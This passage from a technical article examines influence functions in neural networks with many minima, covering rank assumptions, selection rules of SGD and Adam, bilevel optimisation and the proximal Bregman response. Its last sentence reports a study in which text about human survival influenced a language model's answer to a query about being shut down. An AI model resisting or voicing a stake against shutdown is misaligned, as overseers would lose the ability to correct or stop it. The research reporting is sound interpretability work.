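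The paper presents these results as not requiring the Hessian H to be invertible. It assumes instead that [H, ∂R/∂xₖ], the two matrices placed side by side, has full rank. When H is not invertible, the columns of ∂R/∂xₖ must therefore supply the directions that the columns of H do not span, which they cannot do with squared error and an exact fit.

Let rᵢ be the model's error on example i and gᵢ the gradient of its output on that example with respect to the weights. Up to a constant factor, R = Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ. Differentiating a product gives two terms, and one of them always contains an error rᵢ, which is zero at an exact fit. What remains is

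H = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ and ∂R/∂xₖ = gₖ(∂f/∂xₖ)ᵀ

where f is the output on example k. Now take a flat direction u, so that Hu = 0. Then uᵀHu = Σᵢ(gᵢᵀu)² = 0, and every gᵢ is perpendicular to u. Each column of ∂R/∂xₖ is a multiple of gₖ, so it is perpendicular to u as well and adds nothing in that direction. The combined matrix has the same rank as H. The full-rank assumption therefore holds exactly when the Hessian is invertible, which is the case that influence functions already handle.

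The paper's own example violates its rank assumption, which requires a rank of 2. The columns of H are (20, 10) and (10, 5), and the two inputs contribute (4, 2) and (8, 4). All four vectors are multiples of (2, 1), so the rank is 1. Wang and colleagues say that some networks violate their assumptions and that the estimates can still be reasonably accurate.

When the assumption fails, the conclusion can fail too. Suppose the linear two-weight model is trained on two copies of its example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, and starts at the solution (1, 1). If the second input changes to (1, 1 + δ), only (2, 0) fits both examples. That point is 1.41 away from (1, 1) however small δ is, so no κ works. The linear equation still has a line of answers, v₁ + v₂ = −½, but following any of them only reduces the loss by about half and does not lead to a solution. A single ReLU unit that is on for both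 inputs computes the same function, so the problem also arises in the kind of network the theorems describe.

Wang and colleagues give the proof of the second theorem in an extended version of the paper, and this example shows where it fails. They write the solution set as the intersection of the sets that fit each example separately. Changing one input moves only one of these sets, and they apply the bound on how far that set moves to the intersection as well. But an intersection can move much further than the sets that form it, as the crossing point of two nearly parallel lines does when one of them tilts.

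The step can fail even when the Hessian is invertible. With inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) and targets 2 and 2.01, the only solution is (1, 1). Changing the second input to (1, 1.02) moves the solution to (1.5, 0.5). That is a distance of 0.71, but the theorem's constant gives a bound of about 0.01.

If a smooth model meets the full-rank condition in Cooper's theorem, which requires the gradients gᵢ to be linearly independent, its exact fits form a manifold that varies with the data and has the Lipschitz-like property. This follows from the standard theory in Dontchev and Rockafellar's book. The condition excludes duplicates and is hard for real networks to meet. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's digit networks did not meet it because most of their fitting equations were redundant.

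The theorems also define a solution as any point where the gradient of the training loss is zero, which includes saddle points and failed models. In the model w₁w₂x, the weights (0, 0) are a solution for every dataset, although their loss on the original data is 10. A ReLU network whose units are all off for every input is also a solution. So this larger set can be stable even when the set of good solutions is not.

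### The experiment on ResNet56

For large networks, then, the evidence for the method is experimental. Wang and colleagues used ResNet56, an image classifier with 56 layers, and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Starting from pretrained weights, they slightly changed either one or ten images in the direction that raises the loss. They then estimated a shift in the weights by solving the linear equation as a least-squares problem.

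| Images changed | Loss on them with the original weights | Loss on them with the shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0041 | 0.000019 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.000062 |

Solving the problem with different random seeds after changing 500 images gave different shifts, and each one led into the valley of the new loss. This is expected if the equation has many solutions.

The extended version also tests larger changes to the images. A change of 0.2% of the image's norm gives the 0.0045 and 0.000062 in the table. At 0.5%, the shift reduces the loss from 0.15 to 0.005, at 1% from 1.19 to 0.3, and at 2% only from 3.35 to 1.9. The linear estimate therefore quickly becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

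A low loss on the changed images shows that the shift fits those images. A few steps of ordinary gradient descent on them might do the same, but the paper does not make that comparison. The tables also omit the loss on the unchanged images, which a true solution must also fit.

The most direct comparison with retraining is also in the extended version. With ten changed images, retraining moved the weights by 0.0054% of their norm, while the estimated shift was 0.019%, about three and a half times as long. Wang and colleagues do not report the distance between the retrained and the estimated weights, so the two may have moved in different directions. (Anyone who reuses the method should also check its scaling. The printed formula averages the Hessian over all the examples but averages the input term over only the changed ones, which makes the shift too long unless every example changes.)

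### Why a stable set does not mean a stable model

If the Lipschitz-like property holds, some new solution lies close to the old weights, but training may return a different one. For example, two runs on the same data from different initial weights can end at different solutions, even though the solution set is the same.

Fixing the initial weights does not always help. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts (w − x)² for an input x and is trained on one example with target 1. The solutions are x − 1 and x + 1. Both have positive curvature and move exactly as far as x does, so κ = 1. If gradient descent starts at w = 0 with a small learning rate, the weight falls to −0.999 when x = 0.001 and rises to 0.999 when x = −0.001. Changing x from one value to the other moves the solution set by 0.002 but the trained weight by almost 2, because the boundary between the two valleys, at w = x, moves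 past the starting point.

Some measurements have the same value at every solution for a given dataset. For these, we can compare the old weights with the nearest new solution, wherever training ends. The measurement then changes by at most κ times the size of the data change times the steepest slope of the measurement between those two points. Every prediction in Wang and colleagues' small example is such a measurement, because it depends only on the product w₁w₂. The pseudoinverse answer is enough there, and the example cannot show whether following the whole set helps when the measurement differs between solutions.

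When they do disagree, the graphical derivative may not limit the predicted change at all. For the label change in the two-weight model, the predicted change at input (1, 0) can be any number. If the weights have known bounds, the range is finite, but it may still include both increases and decreases. Narrowing it further requires information about which solution training reaches.

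## What decides which solution training reaches?

Training data determine the set of solutions and can also change which solution training reaches. In the two-weight model, raising the target from 2 to 2 + δ moves the line of solutions from a + b = 2 to a + b = 2 + δ. The selection rule, which may involve the initial weights, the optimiser or a penalty, determines where the trained weights land on the new line.

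### A response in two parts

As shown earlier, every answer to the influence equation Hv = −g has the form

v = −H†g + u

The term −H†g moves the weights perpendicular to the solution set, and u moves them along it. The loss does not determine u, but a known selection rule does.

Suppose the rule picks the solution with the lowest value of some criterion R, such as the size of the weights. Suppose also that the solution set is a manifold that keeps its dimension as the data change, and that its tangent directions are exactly the flat ones. Solutions near the trained weights ŵ then have coordinates c, one per flat direction. To first order, the solution at c differs from ŵ by Tc, where the columns of T are tangent directions.

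For each small change ε in the data and each small c, there is one nearby solution, so R becomes an ordinary function of ε and c. At the selected solution, the slope of R in every coordinate c is zero, and this stays true as ε changes. Differentiating that condition gives

K c′ + q = 0, and therefore u = T c′ = −T K⁻¹ q

Here K is the matrix of second derivatives of R along the solution set. The vector q is the rate at which the slope of R along the set changes when the data change and c stays fixed. The derivation follows that of the influence function, but within the solution set and with K in place of the Hessian, so K must also be invertible.

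For example, the criterion R = ½(a²/3 + b²) selects the solution (1.5, 0.5) on the line a + b = 2. When the target rises to 2 + δ, the points on the new line are (1.5 + δ/2 + c, 0.5 + δ/2 − c). The slope of R in c is 4c/3 − δ/3, which is zero at c = δ/4, so K = 4/3, q = −1/3 and u = ¼(1, −1). The total response is (½, ½) + ¼(1, −1) = (¾, ¼), the same as the response found earlier for gradient descent with a learning rate three times as high for a as for b.

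### Gradient descent on linear models

In linear models trained with squared error, gradient descent reaches the solution nearest to its initial weights. Let the model predict w·xᵢ for input xᵢ, and suppose training from w₀ converges to weights ŵ that fit every example. The gradient of each example's loss is the prediction error times xᵢ. Each update therefore changes the weights by a linear combination of the inputs, so the total change ŵ − w₀ is also a linear combination of the inputs.

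Let w′ be any other solution. Both w′ and ŵ fit every example, so (w′ − ŵ)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. The difference w′ − ŵ is then perpendicular to all the inputs, and so to ŵ − w₀. By Pythagoras,

‖w′ − w₀‖² = ‖w′ − ŵ‖² + ‖ŵ − w₀‖²

which is larger than ‖ŵ − w₀‖². So ŵ is the nearest solution. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, state the result for quadratic losses in general. The proof also covers minibatches and momentum, because those updates are still combinations of the inputs. With a separate learning rate ηⱼ for each weight, the same argument works after rescaling the weights, and the criterion becomes the sum of (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)²/ηⱼ. This explains the a²/3 in the example above.

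We can also use the rule to find the effect of deleting an example, for which the influence formula gave zero. The weights trained without example k fit the remaining examples, as ŵ does, and differ from w₀ by a linear combination of the remaining inputs. Their displacement from w₀ is therefore the projection of ŵ − w₀ onto the span of those inputs, so deleting example k removes the part of ŵ − w₀ that is orthogonal to that span.

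Suppose the two-weight model has a second example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The only solution is then (0, 2), and the Hessian is invertible. If we delete the second example and retrain from (0, 0), the model ends at (1, 1), because (1, 1) is the projection of (0, 2) onto the direction (1, 1). If we retrain from (3, 0), it ends at (2.5, −0.5). The deletion therefore raises the prediction at (1, 0) from 0 to 1 for the first starting point and from 0 to 2.5 for the second, even though both starting points lead to the same weights when the second example is included.

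Even for small changes, the nearest-solution rule does not always give u = 0. It does when only the targets change, because the solution set then shifts without turning. Suppose instead that the input of the model's only example changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1 + δ), which tilts the line of solutions. Three starting points that all lead to (1, 1) give different responses:

| Initial weights | Part across the set, −H†g | Part along the set, u | Change in the prediction at (1, 0) |
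|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−½, −½) | (0, 0) | −0.5δ |
| (0, 0) | (−½, −½) | (−½, ½) | −δ |
| (5, 5) | (−½, −½) | (2, −2) | +1.5δ |

In this example, u is proportional to the distance the weights moved during training. For the last two starting points, the pseudoinverse alone gives half the true change or the wrong sign.

### Selection maps

Arbel and Mairal describe rules of this kind for nonlinear models, which they call selection maps. A selection map takes the data and the initial weights and returns one point where the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the gradient is already zero at the initial weights, the map must return them unchanged. Under Arbel and Mairal's assumptions, the end point of gradient flow defines a selection map.

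To differentiate this map, they track how sensitive the weights are to the data throughout training. At each moment, the change in the data alters the gradient, which adds to the sensitivity, while the curvature of the loss shrinks the sensitivity already built up. Flat directions have no curvature, so nothing shrinks the sensitivity that builds up along them.

This explains the table. While the model still has an error on its example, tilting the input also tilts the gradient, which pushes the weights slightly along the line of solutions. No later step reverses the push. A run that starts at a solution has no error, so u = 0. This agrees with the earlier theorem that the pseudoinverse gives the exact response when training starts at a local minimum.

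The theorem assumes that the loss grows without limit as the weights do. Arbel and Mairal suggest ensuring this with a small L2 penalty, but this also gives curvature to most of the flat directions. So the theorem is easiest to apply to models with few flat directions left.

The nearest-solution rule still holds in some nonlinear models. Bocchi and colleagues found that training their quadratic networks with a small learning rate on a stream of fresh examples consistently reaches the zero-loss solution closest to the random initial weights. This happens because a certain quantity stays constant throughout training.

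For the model w₁w₂x with target 1 at input 1, the rule that training reaches the solution nearest its starting point is only approximately true. Gradient flow conserves w₁² − w₂², so a run that starts at (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0) ends at about (2.058, 0.486), while the solution nearest the starting point is about (2.107, 0.475).

### Gradient noise and flatter regions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, which adds noise to every step. This noise can keep moving the weights along the solution set after the model has fitted the data. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) develops a general theory of this movement. Its main case is label noise, where the developer adds either s or −s to the target, chosen at random at each step.

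The noise keeps pushing the weights off the solution set, and the gradient pulls them back. The pushes average out to zero, but when the valley around the set is steeper in some places than in others, a small part of the pull points, on average, along the set towards the wider parts.

We can calculate the effect exactly for the model w₁w₂x. If e is the error against the noisy target, one step with learning rate η replaces w₁ by w₁ − ηe·w₂ and w₂ by w₂ − ηe·w₁. Expanding the squares shows what happens to the difference D = w₁² − w₂²:

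D after the step = (1 − η²e²) × D before the step

Without label noise, e goes to zero as the model fits its example, and D stops shrinking. With label noise, e² stays near s² on average, so D keeps shrinking towards zero. The weights slide along the hyperbola to (1, 1), or to (−1, −1) on the other branch. These are the flattest solutions, because the curvature across the hyperbola, w₁² + w₂², is smallest there.

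This drift is slow. With η = 0.01 and s = 0.5, the model fits its example within a few hundred steps, but D takes about 27,000 steps to halve.

Li, Wang and Arora prove the general version in the limit of small learning rates. With label noise and squared error, the weights move along the solution set at an average velocity per step of

−(η²s²/4) × the part of ∇ tr H that is tangent to the set

where tr H, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of all its curvatures. Blanc and colleagues had shown in 2020 that the trace falls in this way over roughly η^(−1.6) steps, too few for the weights to move far when η is small. The new analysis covers η^(−2) steps, enough to follow the drift all the way along the set. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) treats the phase before the drift. In its setting, label-noise SGD with a vanishing learning rate follows gradient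 flow, which approaches the zero-loss set exponentially fast.

The rule that selects among solutions can matter as much as the amount of data. Li, Wang and Arora consider a model that multiplies input xⱼ by uⱼ² − vⱼ², and a target that depends on only κ of the d inputs. SGD with label noise learns the target from almost any starting point, using a number of examples proportional to κ ln d. Gradient descent from very large initial weights needs a number proportional to d. With only a tenth as many examples as inputs, its expected error is at least 90% of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

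Other kinds of noise lead to other rules. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights wander randomly along the set of solutions, so the end point varies from run to run. It also makes them drift towards solutions where the product of the nonzero curvatures is smaller. If the only noise comes from sampling examples, both the noise and the drift it causes stop once the model fits every example exactly, because every example's gradient is then zero.

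Before that point, sampling noise can still affect which solution training approaches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) summarises earlier findings that this noise pulls networks towards simpler subnetworks, in which some units vanish or duplicate others, and, in simple linear networks, towards sparser solutions.

Developers usually train large networks with Adam rather than plain SGD. Adam adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries. SGD instead lowers the trace, which is the sum of the entries themselves.

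The difference between SGD and Adam can change what the model predicts. For example, if a model predicts a²x₁ + b²x₂ and is trained on input (1, 1) with target 2, its solutions form the circle a² + b² = 2. The diagonal entries of the Hessian are 4a² and 4b². Their sum is 8 at every solution, so label noise causes no drift under SGD. The sum of their square roots is 2|a| + 2|b|, which is 4 at (1, 1) but only 2.83 where one weight is zero. Adam therefore drifts towards solutions that use only one input, and the prediction at (1, 0) moves towards 0 or 2.

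In Li, Wen and Lyu's experiments, this tendency helped Adam recover sparse targets from less data than SGD needed. It gave no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the goal is a low-rank matrix.

### How an example with zero gradient can still matter

The trace of the Hessian depends on the data, unlike the nearest-solution criterion. At an exact fit with squared error, the trace is the average over the examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖², where f(xᵢ) is the model's output on example i. Fitting an example perfectly makes the gradient of its loss zero but not the gradient of the output, so the example still contributes to the trace.

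Exact duplicates isolate this effect, because removing one leaves the solution set unchanged. Take the model from the κ ln d result, write βⱼ for uⱼ² − vⱼ², and train it on three copies of an example with input (2, 1, 0) and target 2, plus one example with input (0, 2, 1) and target 4. The solutions form a line in β. For a given β, the trace is lowest when one of uⱼ and vⱼ is zero for each j, and the overall minimum is at one of two points on the line. The table gives the squared size of the output gradient at each:

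| β | Input (2, 1, 0) | Input (0, 2, 1) | Total with three copies of the first example | Total with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | 8 | 32 | 56 | 40 |
| (1, 0, 4) | 16 | 16 | 64 | 32 |

With three copies, the drift leads to (0, 2, 0). If we delete two copies, the drift leads to (1, 0, 4), and the prediction at input (1, 0, 0) changes from 0 to 1. The influence formula gives zero for this deletion. That is correct for the solution set, which stays the same, but it misses the change in the trained model.

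### Warm and cold starts in nested optimisation

Selection rules matter especially in bilevel optimisation, where one training problem is nested inside another. For example, a developer may want to choose the proportions of a data mixture so that a model trained on it has a low loss on held-out data. The inner problem trains the model, and the outer problem adjusts the mixture. If the inner problem has many solutions, the held-out loss for a given mixture is ambiguous because it can differ between solutions.

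When the inner problem has many solutions, mathematicians have traditionally assumed that it returns either the best one for the outer objective (the optimistic version) or the worst (the pessimistic version). Vicol and colleagues point out that the usual algorithms instead retrain the model after every outer step, from either a cold start or a warm start.

When the inner loss is quadratic and training runs to convergence, a cold-started run ends at the point in the current solution set nearest to the initial weights, and a warm-started run ends at the point nearest to the previous solution. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains to convergence on one example at a time, alternating between the one at (1, 1) with target 2 and the one at (1, 0) with target 0. With warm starts, its weights move to (1, 1), then to (0, 1), (0.5, 1.5), (0, 1.5) and so on towards (0, 2), which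 fits both examples. After enough alternations, the model nearly fits the first example even when it has just trained on the second, whereas a cold start on the second example alone stays at (0, 0), which doesn't fit the first.

Vicol and colleagues measured this effect in dataset distillation, which looks for a tiny synthetic dataset such that a model trained on it performs well on the original data. Using handwritten digits, they adjusted either one or ten synthetic images and measured accuracy on the original ones:

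| Procedure | One synthetic image | Ten synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| New model trained on the final images from the warm start | 12.9% | 17.1% |

A classifier cannot learn all ten digits from a single image. But during the warm-started run, the image and its label kept changing, and the model's weights retained what it had learned from earlier versions. A new model trained on only the final images learned little.

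The same happened when they tuned a network that transforms training images before a classifier sees them. Accuracy on the digits was 92.81% with a warm start, but 9.15% after retraining with the final transformation. If a model is trained in stages, attributing its behavior only to the final dataset can therefore miss most of the data that shaped it.

The outer problem can also have many solutions, and the method used to approximate the derivative then affects which one training reaches. Vicol and colleagues adjusted the targets of 13 synthetic points so that a regression would fit one original point. More accurate approximations of the inverse Hessian led to targets with a smaller norm. Less accurate approximations led to different targets that also fitted the original point.

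### Selecting by validation loss

Masiha and colleagues study the optimistic version. Let θ be the outer variable, such as the mixture proportions, and let R be the validation loss. For each θ, they select the solution with the lowest R and call that lowest value F(θ). Under their assumptions on the solution set, which include a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, they prove that F is continuously differentiable wherever the selected solution is unique for all nearby θ. The solution set itself can still have infinitely many members. For a single outer variable, the derivative is

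dF/dθ = ∂R/∂θ − ∇R(ŵ)ᵀ H† g

where g is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss at ŵ changes with θ. Apart from the direct effect ∂R/∂θ, this is the usual influence formula with a pseudoinverse. It contains no u, even though the selected weights may well move along the set.

This is because R is both the criterion for selecting the solution and the quantity being differentiated. By the chain rule, movement along the set changes R at the rate ∇Rᵀu. The selected solution has the lowest R on the set, so R has zero slope along the set there and this term is zero. For any other measurement m, the corresponding term ∇mᵀu is generally not zero.

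The earlier example with R = ½(a²/3 + b²) shows both cases. When the target rises by δ, the lowest value of R becomes (2 + δ)²/8, which grows at rate ½ at δ = 0. The gradient of R at the selected solution (1.5, 0.5) is (½, ½), and its dot product with the pseudoinverse part (½, ½) is also ½, so the formula is exact for R. For the prediction at (1, 0), the pseudoinverse part again gives ½, but the true rate is ¾.

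The formula also requires that training select among solutions by validation loss, which ordinary training does not do. Arbel and Mairal objected to the optimistic version in 2022 because the procedure that fits the model should not have access to the validation data. F therefore describes how the best available model responds to a change in the data, but the model that training returns may respond differently.

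Uniqueness matters because a tie can make the selected solution jump. In Masiha and colleagues' example, the solutions form a circle of radius r = √(1 + θ²), which grows smoothly with θ. The validation loss is A(θ)·w₁ + w₂², where A(θ) = e^(−1/θ²) sin(10/θ). Its minimum on the circle is at (−r, 0) when A is positive and at (r, 0) when A is negative, so the minimum loss is F(θ) = −r|A(θ)|. Although every function in the problem is smooth, F has a kink wherever A changes sign, at θ = 10/(jπ) for every nonzero integer j, and infinitely many of these kinks lie near θ = 0. F is continuous at each kink, but the selected weights jump to the opposite side of the circle, and any measurement that depends on w₁ jumps with them.

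Even when the selected solution is unique, its weights may not have a derivative with respect to θ. They change smoothly with θ if K is invertible, but the derivative can fail to exist if R has no curvature along the set at the selected solution, which makes K singular. In a second example on the same circle, F is continuously differentiable everywhere, yet changing a coefficient of the validation loss from zero to one millionth moves one of the selected weights by about 0.27.

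### Sampling solutions and then differentiating

Masiha and colleagues turn their theorem into an algorithm that selects a solution before differentiating. It draws N samples of the weights from a distribution concentrated near the solution set and keeps the sample with the lowest validation loss. It then computes the derivative at that sample, with a little damping, and uses the result to update θ.

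Finding the best member of a large set by sampling is difficult. If the set has k dimensions and the algorithm draws N samples, the expected squared distance between the chosen sample and the true selection includes a term proportional to N^(−1/k). Halving this term takes 2ᵏ times as many samples, which is twice as many for a curve and 1,024 times as many for a ten-dimensional set. Lanzillotta and Hofmann found at least 3,221 flat directions in their small digit networks, which would make the factor about 10⁹⁷⁰. Masiha and colleagues show that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. They describe their bound as a guarantee that the method converges, not as an estimate of practical running time.

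The experiments with language models therefore used a version that needs much less computation. They adjusted the proportions of ten sources of training text, using a validation loss based on grade-school maths problems. At each outer step, four branches started from the current weights with slightly different noise, and each took a single step of SGD. The algorithm kept the branch with the lowest validation loss and differentiated there. After the proportions were final, each method sampled 20,000 examples from its mixture and fine-tuned the model on them once.

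The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. ScaleBiO is an earlier method for choosing data proportions, and the one-branch version omits the selection step:

| Model | Equal proportions | ScaleBiO | One branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.06% | 66.19% | 73.77% | 74.85% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 60.03% | 75.74% | 68.46% | 82.03% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.08% | 79.62% | 80.14% | 80.86% |
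| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.19% | 88.4% | 86.81% | 92.58% |

On harder competition problems, four branches beat one by 4.71 points for Qwen-2-7B and 6.50 for Qwen2.5-32B, but by less than 0.4 for the other two models.

These results come from a single random seed, and two of the paper's checks suggest that chance plays a large part. For Qwen-2-7B, ScaleBiO and the one-branch version both took 99.6% of the mixture from the same source, but their models scored 75.74% and 68.46%. This gap of more than seven points, from nearly identical data, is larger than the gain from selection for three of the four models.

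Scores also varied erratically with the number of branches. Two branches scored 76.65% and four scored 82.03%, but eight scored 66.19%, below the one-branch version. All these runs had nine hours, so those with more branches made fewer updates to the mixture, which may explain part of the drop.

The experiments also provide little evidence about solution sets. Branches that differ by one step of SGD have not reached different solutions, and the final models come from ordinary fine-tuning, which discards the selected branch, so any benefit must come through the data mixture. For Qwen-2-7B, four branches led to a different mixture, with 94.0% from the source DART-Math.

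A smaller experiment with GPT-2, using 1,000 clean and 9,000 corrupted examples, gave a cleaner but weaker result. The version with selection gave the clean source a weight of 0.962, compared with 0.930 for the version with one branch, and lowered the test loss from 2.454 to 2.437.

### What is unknown about large training runs

No one has proved a rule for which solution training selects in a large language model. Li, Wen and Lyu note that the theory of what Adam selects is not yet rigorous, although developers use Adam more widely than SGD, especially for language models. Their theorem assumes a constant learning rate and a smooth, bounded manifold of minima, and the formula with square roots also requires label noise. In practice, developers typically vary the learning rate, add weight decay and stop while the loss is still falling.

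Theories of Adam differ on whether it moves towards sharper or flatter regions of the loss. Cattaneo and colleagues argued in 2024 that Adam with exact gradients and typical settings moves towards sharper regions. Li, Wen and Lyu found that with gradient noise it moves towards flatter ones in the long run. Both results can hold because they cover different noise and lengths of training, but no one has established which better describes a real training run.

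The drift along the solution set takes on the order of 1/η² steps, or about 11 million at a learning rate of η = 0.0003. A shorter run may complete only part of the drift, in which case its end point still depends on where it first came close to the set. That location depends on the initial weights, the order of the data and everything else that happened earlier in training, so a criterion based only on the solution set cannot predict u.

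## What do influence functions measure in a network with many minima?

The influence formula uses only the trained weights, the data and the loss, so it leaves out any movement along the solution set that depends on training history. Researchers still apply it to networks with billions of weights, and since 2020 they have disagreed about how to interpret the results.

### The finding that influence estimates are fragile

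Koh and Liang's estimates worked well on a small convolutional network with about 2,600 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the estimates also work well on other networks. They began with a network trained on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, because the network was small enough for them to compute and invert its exact Hessian.

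Each Iris network was trained for 60,000 steps of gradient descent. The true effect of an example was measured by removing it and training for another 7,500 steps from the trained weights. The estimated and true effects of the most influential sixth of the training examples were then compared on the test example with the highest loss.

For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The estimate without weight decay used damping of 0.001 because the Hessian was singular. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

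Basu and colleagues blamed the straight-line approximation, which they thought grew worse as the curvature of the loss increased with depth. Different starting weights cannot explain the Iris results, because every retraining was a warm start. But damping may explain part of them. Damping of 0.001 multiplies a pull along a nearly flat direction by about 1,000, while 7,500 steps of gradient descent multiply it by 7,500 times the learning rate. The estimated movement along these directions therefore matches the movement in retraining only if the learning rate is about 0.13.

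The study also tested larger image classifiers, up to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For these models, leave-one-out retraining itself gave noisy results, so a poor match between those results and the influence estimates does not show that the estimates were wrong.

### Five steps from retraining to the formula

In 2022, Bae and colleagues replied that influence estimates are reasonably accurate answers to a different question. They started from leave-one-out retraining with the original initial weights and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate:

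| Name of the difference | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Start from the initial weights | Start from the trained weights |
| Proximity gap | Let the weights move freely | Penalise distance from the trained weights |
| Non-convergence gap | Fit the training targets | Match the trained model's own predictions |
| Linearisation error | Minimise the resulting objective | Follow its tangent |
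| Solver error | Solve the linear equation exactly | Solve it approximately |

The first three differences are called gaps because each separates two questions that someone might reasonably ask. Only the last two are errors in answering a fixed question.

The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding γ to every curvature changes the formula in the same way as adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖² to the loss. The penalty keeps the weights near their trained values, much as limiting the number of training steps would.

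The non-convergence gap arises when training ends early. Suppose we fit the one-weight model from the first section to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and stop training when the weight is 3, before it reaches the mean of 4. If we then remove the 10 and train to convergence, the weight moves from 3 to 2, a change of −1. But training longer on all four numbers would have raised the weight by 1, so the removal accounts for a change of −2. Leave-one-out retraining mixes the effect of training longer with the effect of removing the 10, and someone who wants to know about the 10 is interested only in the effect of removing it.

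### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three changes together define a new objective. Let ŵ now stand for the final weights, whether or not training converged. Let ŷ be the model's current output on example i and y its output with weights w. The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at y lies above its tangent at ŷ:

Dᵢ(w) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(ŷ) − ∇ℓᵢ(ŷ)ᵀ(y − ŷ)

For the squared error ½(y − target)², the target cancels and Dᵢ is simply ½(y − ŷ)². For cross-entropy, minimising Dᵢ amounts to training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels. The proximal Bregman response function returns the weights that minimise

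(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(w) − ε ℓₖ(w) + (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to what they were, the second makes the fit to example k worse, and the third keeps the weights close to ŵ.

At ε = 0, the minimum is at ŵ even if training stopped early, because the first and third terms are zero there and cannot be negative. To find how it moves, we need the Hessian of the objective at ŵ. The curvature of the network's own outputs enters this Hessian only after multiplication by the slope of Dᵢ at ŷ, which is zero. What remains is the Gauss–Newton matrix G plus γ in every direction. No curvature is below γ, so the implicit function theorem applies and gives

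w′(0) = (G + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(ŵ)

This is the damped influence formula that researchers use in practice, so that formula is the exact derivative of a well-defined function, even when G is singular and training has not converged.

In the example that stopped at 3, with no damping, the new objective has its minimum at 0.67, a change of −2.33. The influence formula gives a change of −1.75, and removing the 10 changes the converged solution by −2.

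The two-weight model shows what damping does. Adding an example with input (1, 0), target 0 and weight 0.001 gave an influence equation with no solution. The proximal objective for the same change does have a minimum, and the table shows how far a moves to reach it:

| Damping γ | Influence estimate | Exact minimum of the proximal objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0052 | −0.0052 |
| 0.01 | −0.050 | −0.048 |
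| 0.001 | −0.500 | −0.333 |
| 0.0001 | −5.000 | −0.833 |

With strong damping, the influence estimate is accurate for this restricted question but far from −1, the change in a without damping. With weak damping, the proximal minimum approaches −1, but the tangent overshoots it badly. Researchers who choose different values of γ are therefore measuring different things.

### How well do the estimates match?

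Bae and colleagues measured the five differences in networks including image classifiers, an eight-layer autoencoder and a small transformer trained on text. For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The three gaps accounted for most of the mismatch with retraining, and for most networks the two errors were at least ten times smaller. The non-convergence gap was the largest in the transformer, which trained for only ten passes through the data.

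They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of result on a tenth of the MNIST digits. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation, then the rank correlation:

| Compared with | Multilayer perceptron | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55, 0.01 | −0.19, 0.12 | −0.16, −0.08 | 0.45, −0.07 | 0.09, −0.06 |
| Warm start | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.32, 0.25 | 0.51, 0.58 | −0.28, −0.51 | 0.02, 0.09 |
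| Proximal Bregman response | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.93, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.77 | 0.81, 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated sets of numbers have a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in twenty. The individual figures for cold and warm starts are therefore unreliable, but together they show no consistent match. A few extreme examples can also dominate the ordinary correlation, which is probably why LeNet scores 0.93 on one measure and 0.52 on the other.

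Some of the mismatch with retraining is noise, because changing the random seed can change a network much more than deleting one example does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects when they compared single runs of a small network. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. A low correlation in a single-run test, such as those of 2020 and 2022, is therefore weak evidence against any method. The result does not validate the influence formula itself, though, because the predictions came from differentiating through training, a method described below.

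### What can the narrower question support?

Bae and colleagues constructed the proximal objective so that its derivative would be the influence formula. The high correlations in the last row therefore show that the linear approximation and the approximate solver introduce little error, but they cannot show that the objective is the right one for a given purpose.

This objective suits questions about the existing model. If a small change in the fit to one training example would strongly affect a bad prediction and little else, that example is worth inspecting because it may be mislabeled. The objective does not suit questions about how the model would have turned out if it had never been trained on an example. When we delete the only example of the two-weight model, the first two terms cancel and the proximal minimum stays at (1, 1), but a cold start without the example ends at (0, 0).

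This distinction matters most for large language models, which nobody can retrain thousands of times to check. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, a compact approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix, to estimate influence in models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) describes one of their results, that passages about human survival were highly influential for a query about an AI being shut down, although they shared few words with it.

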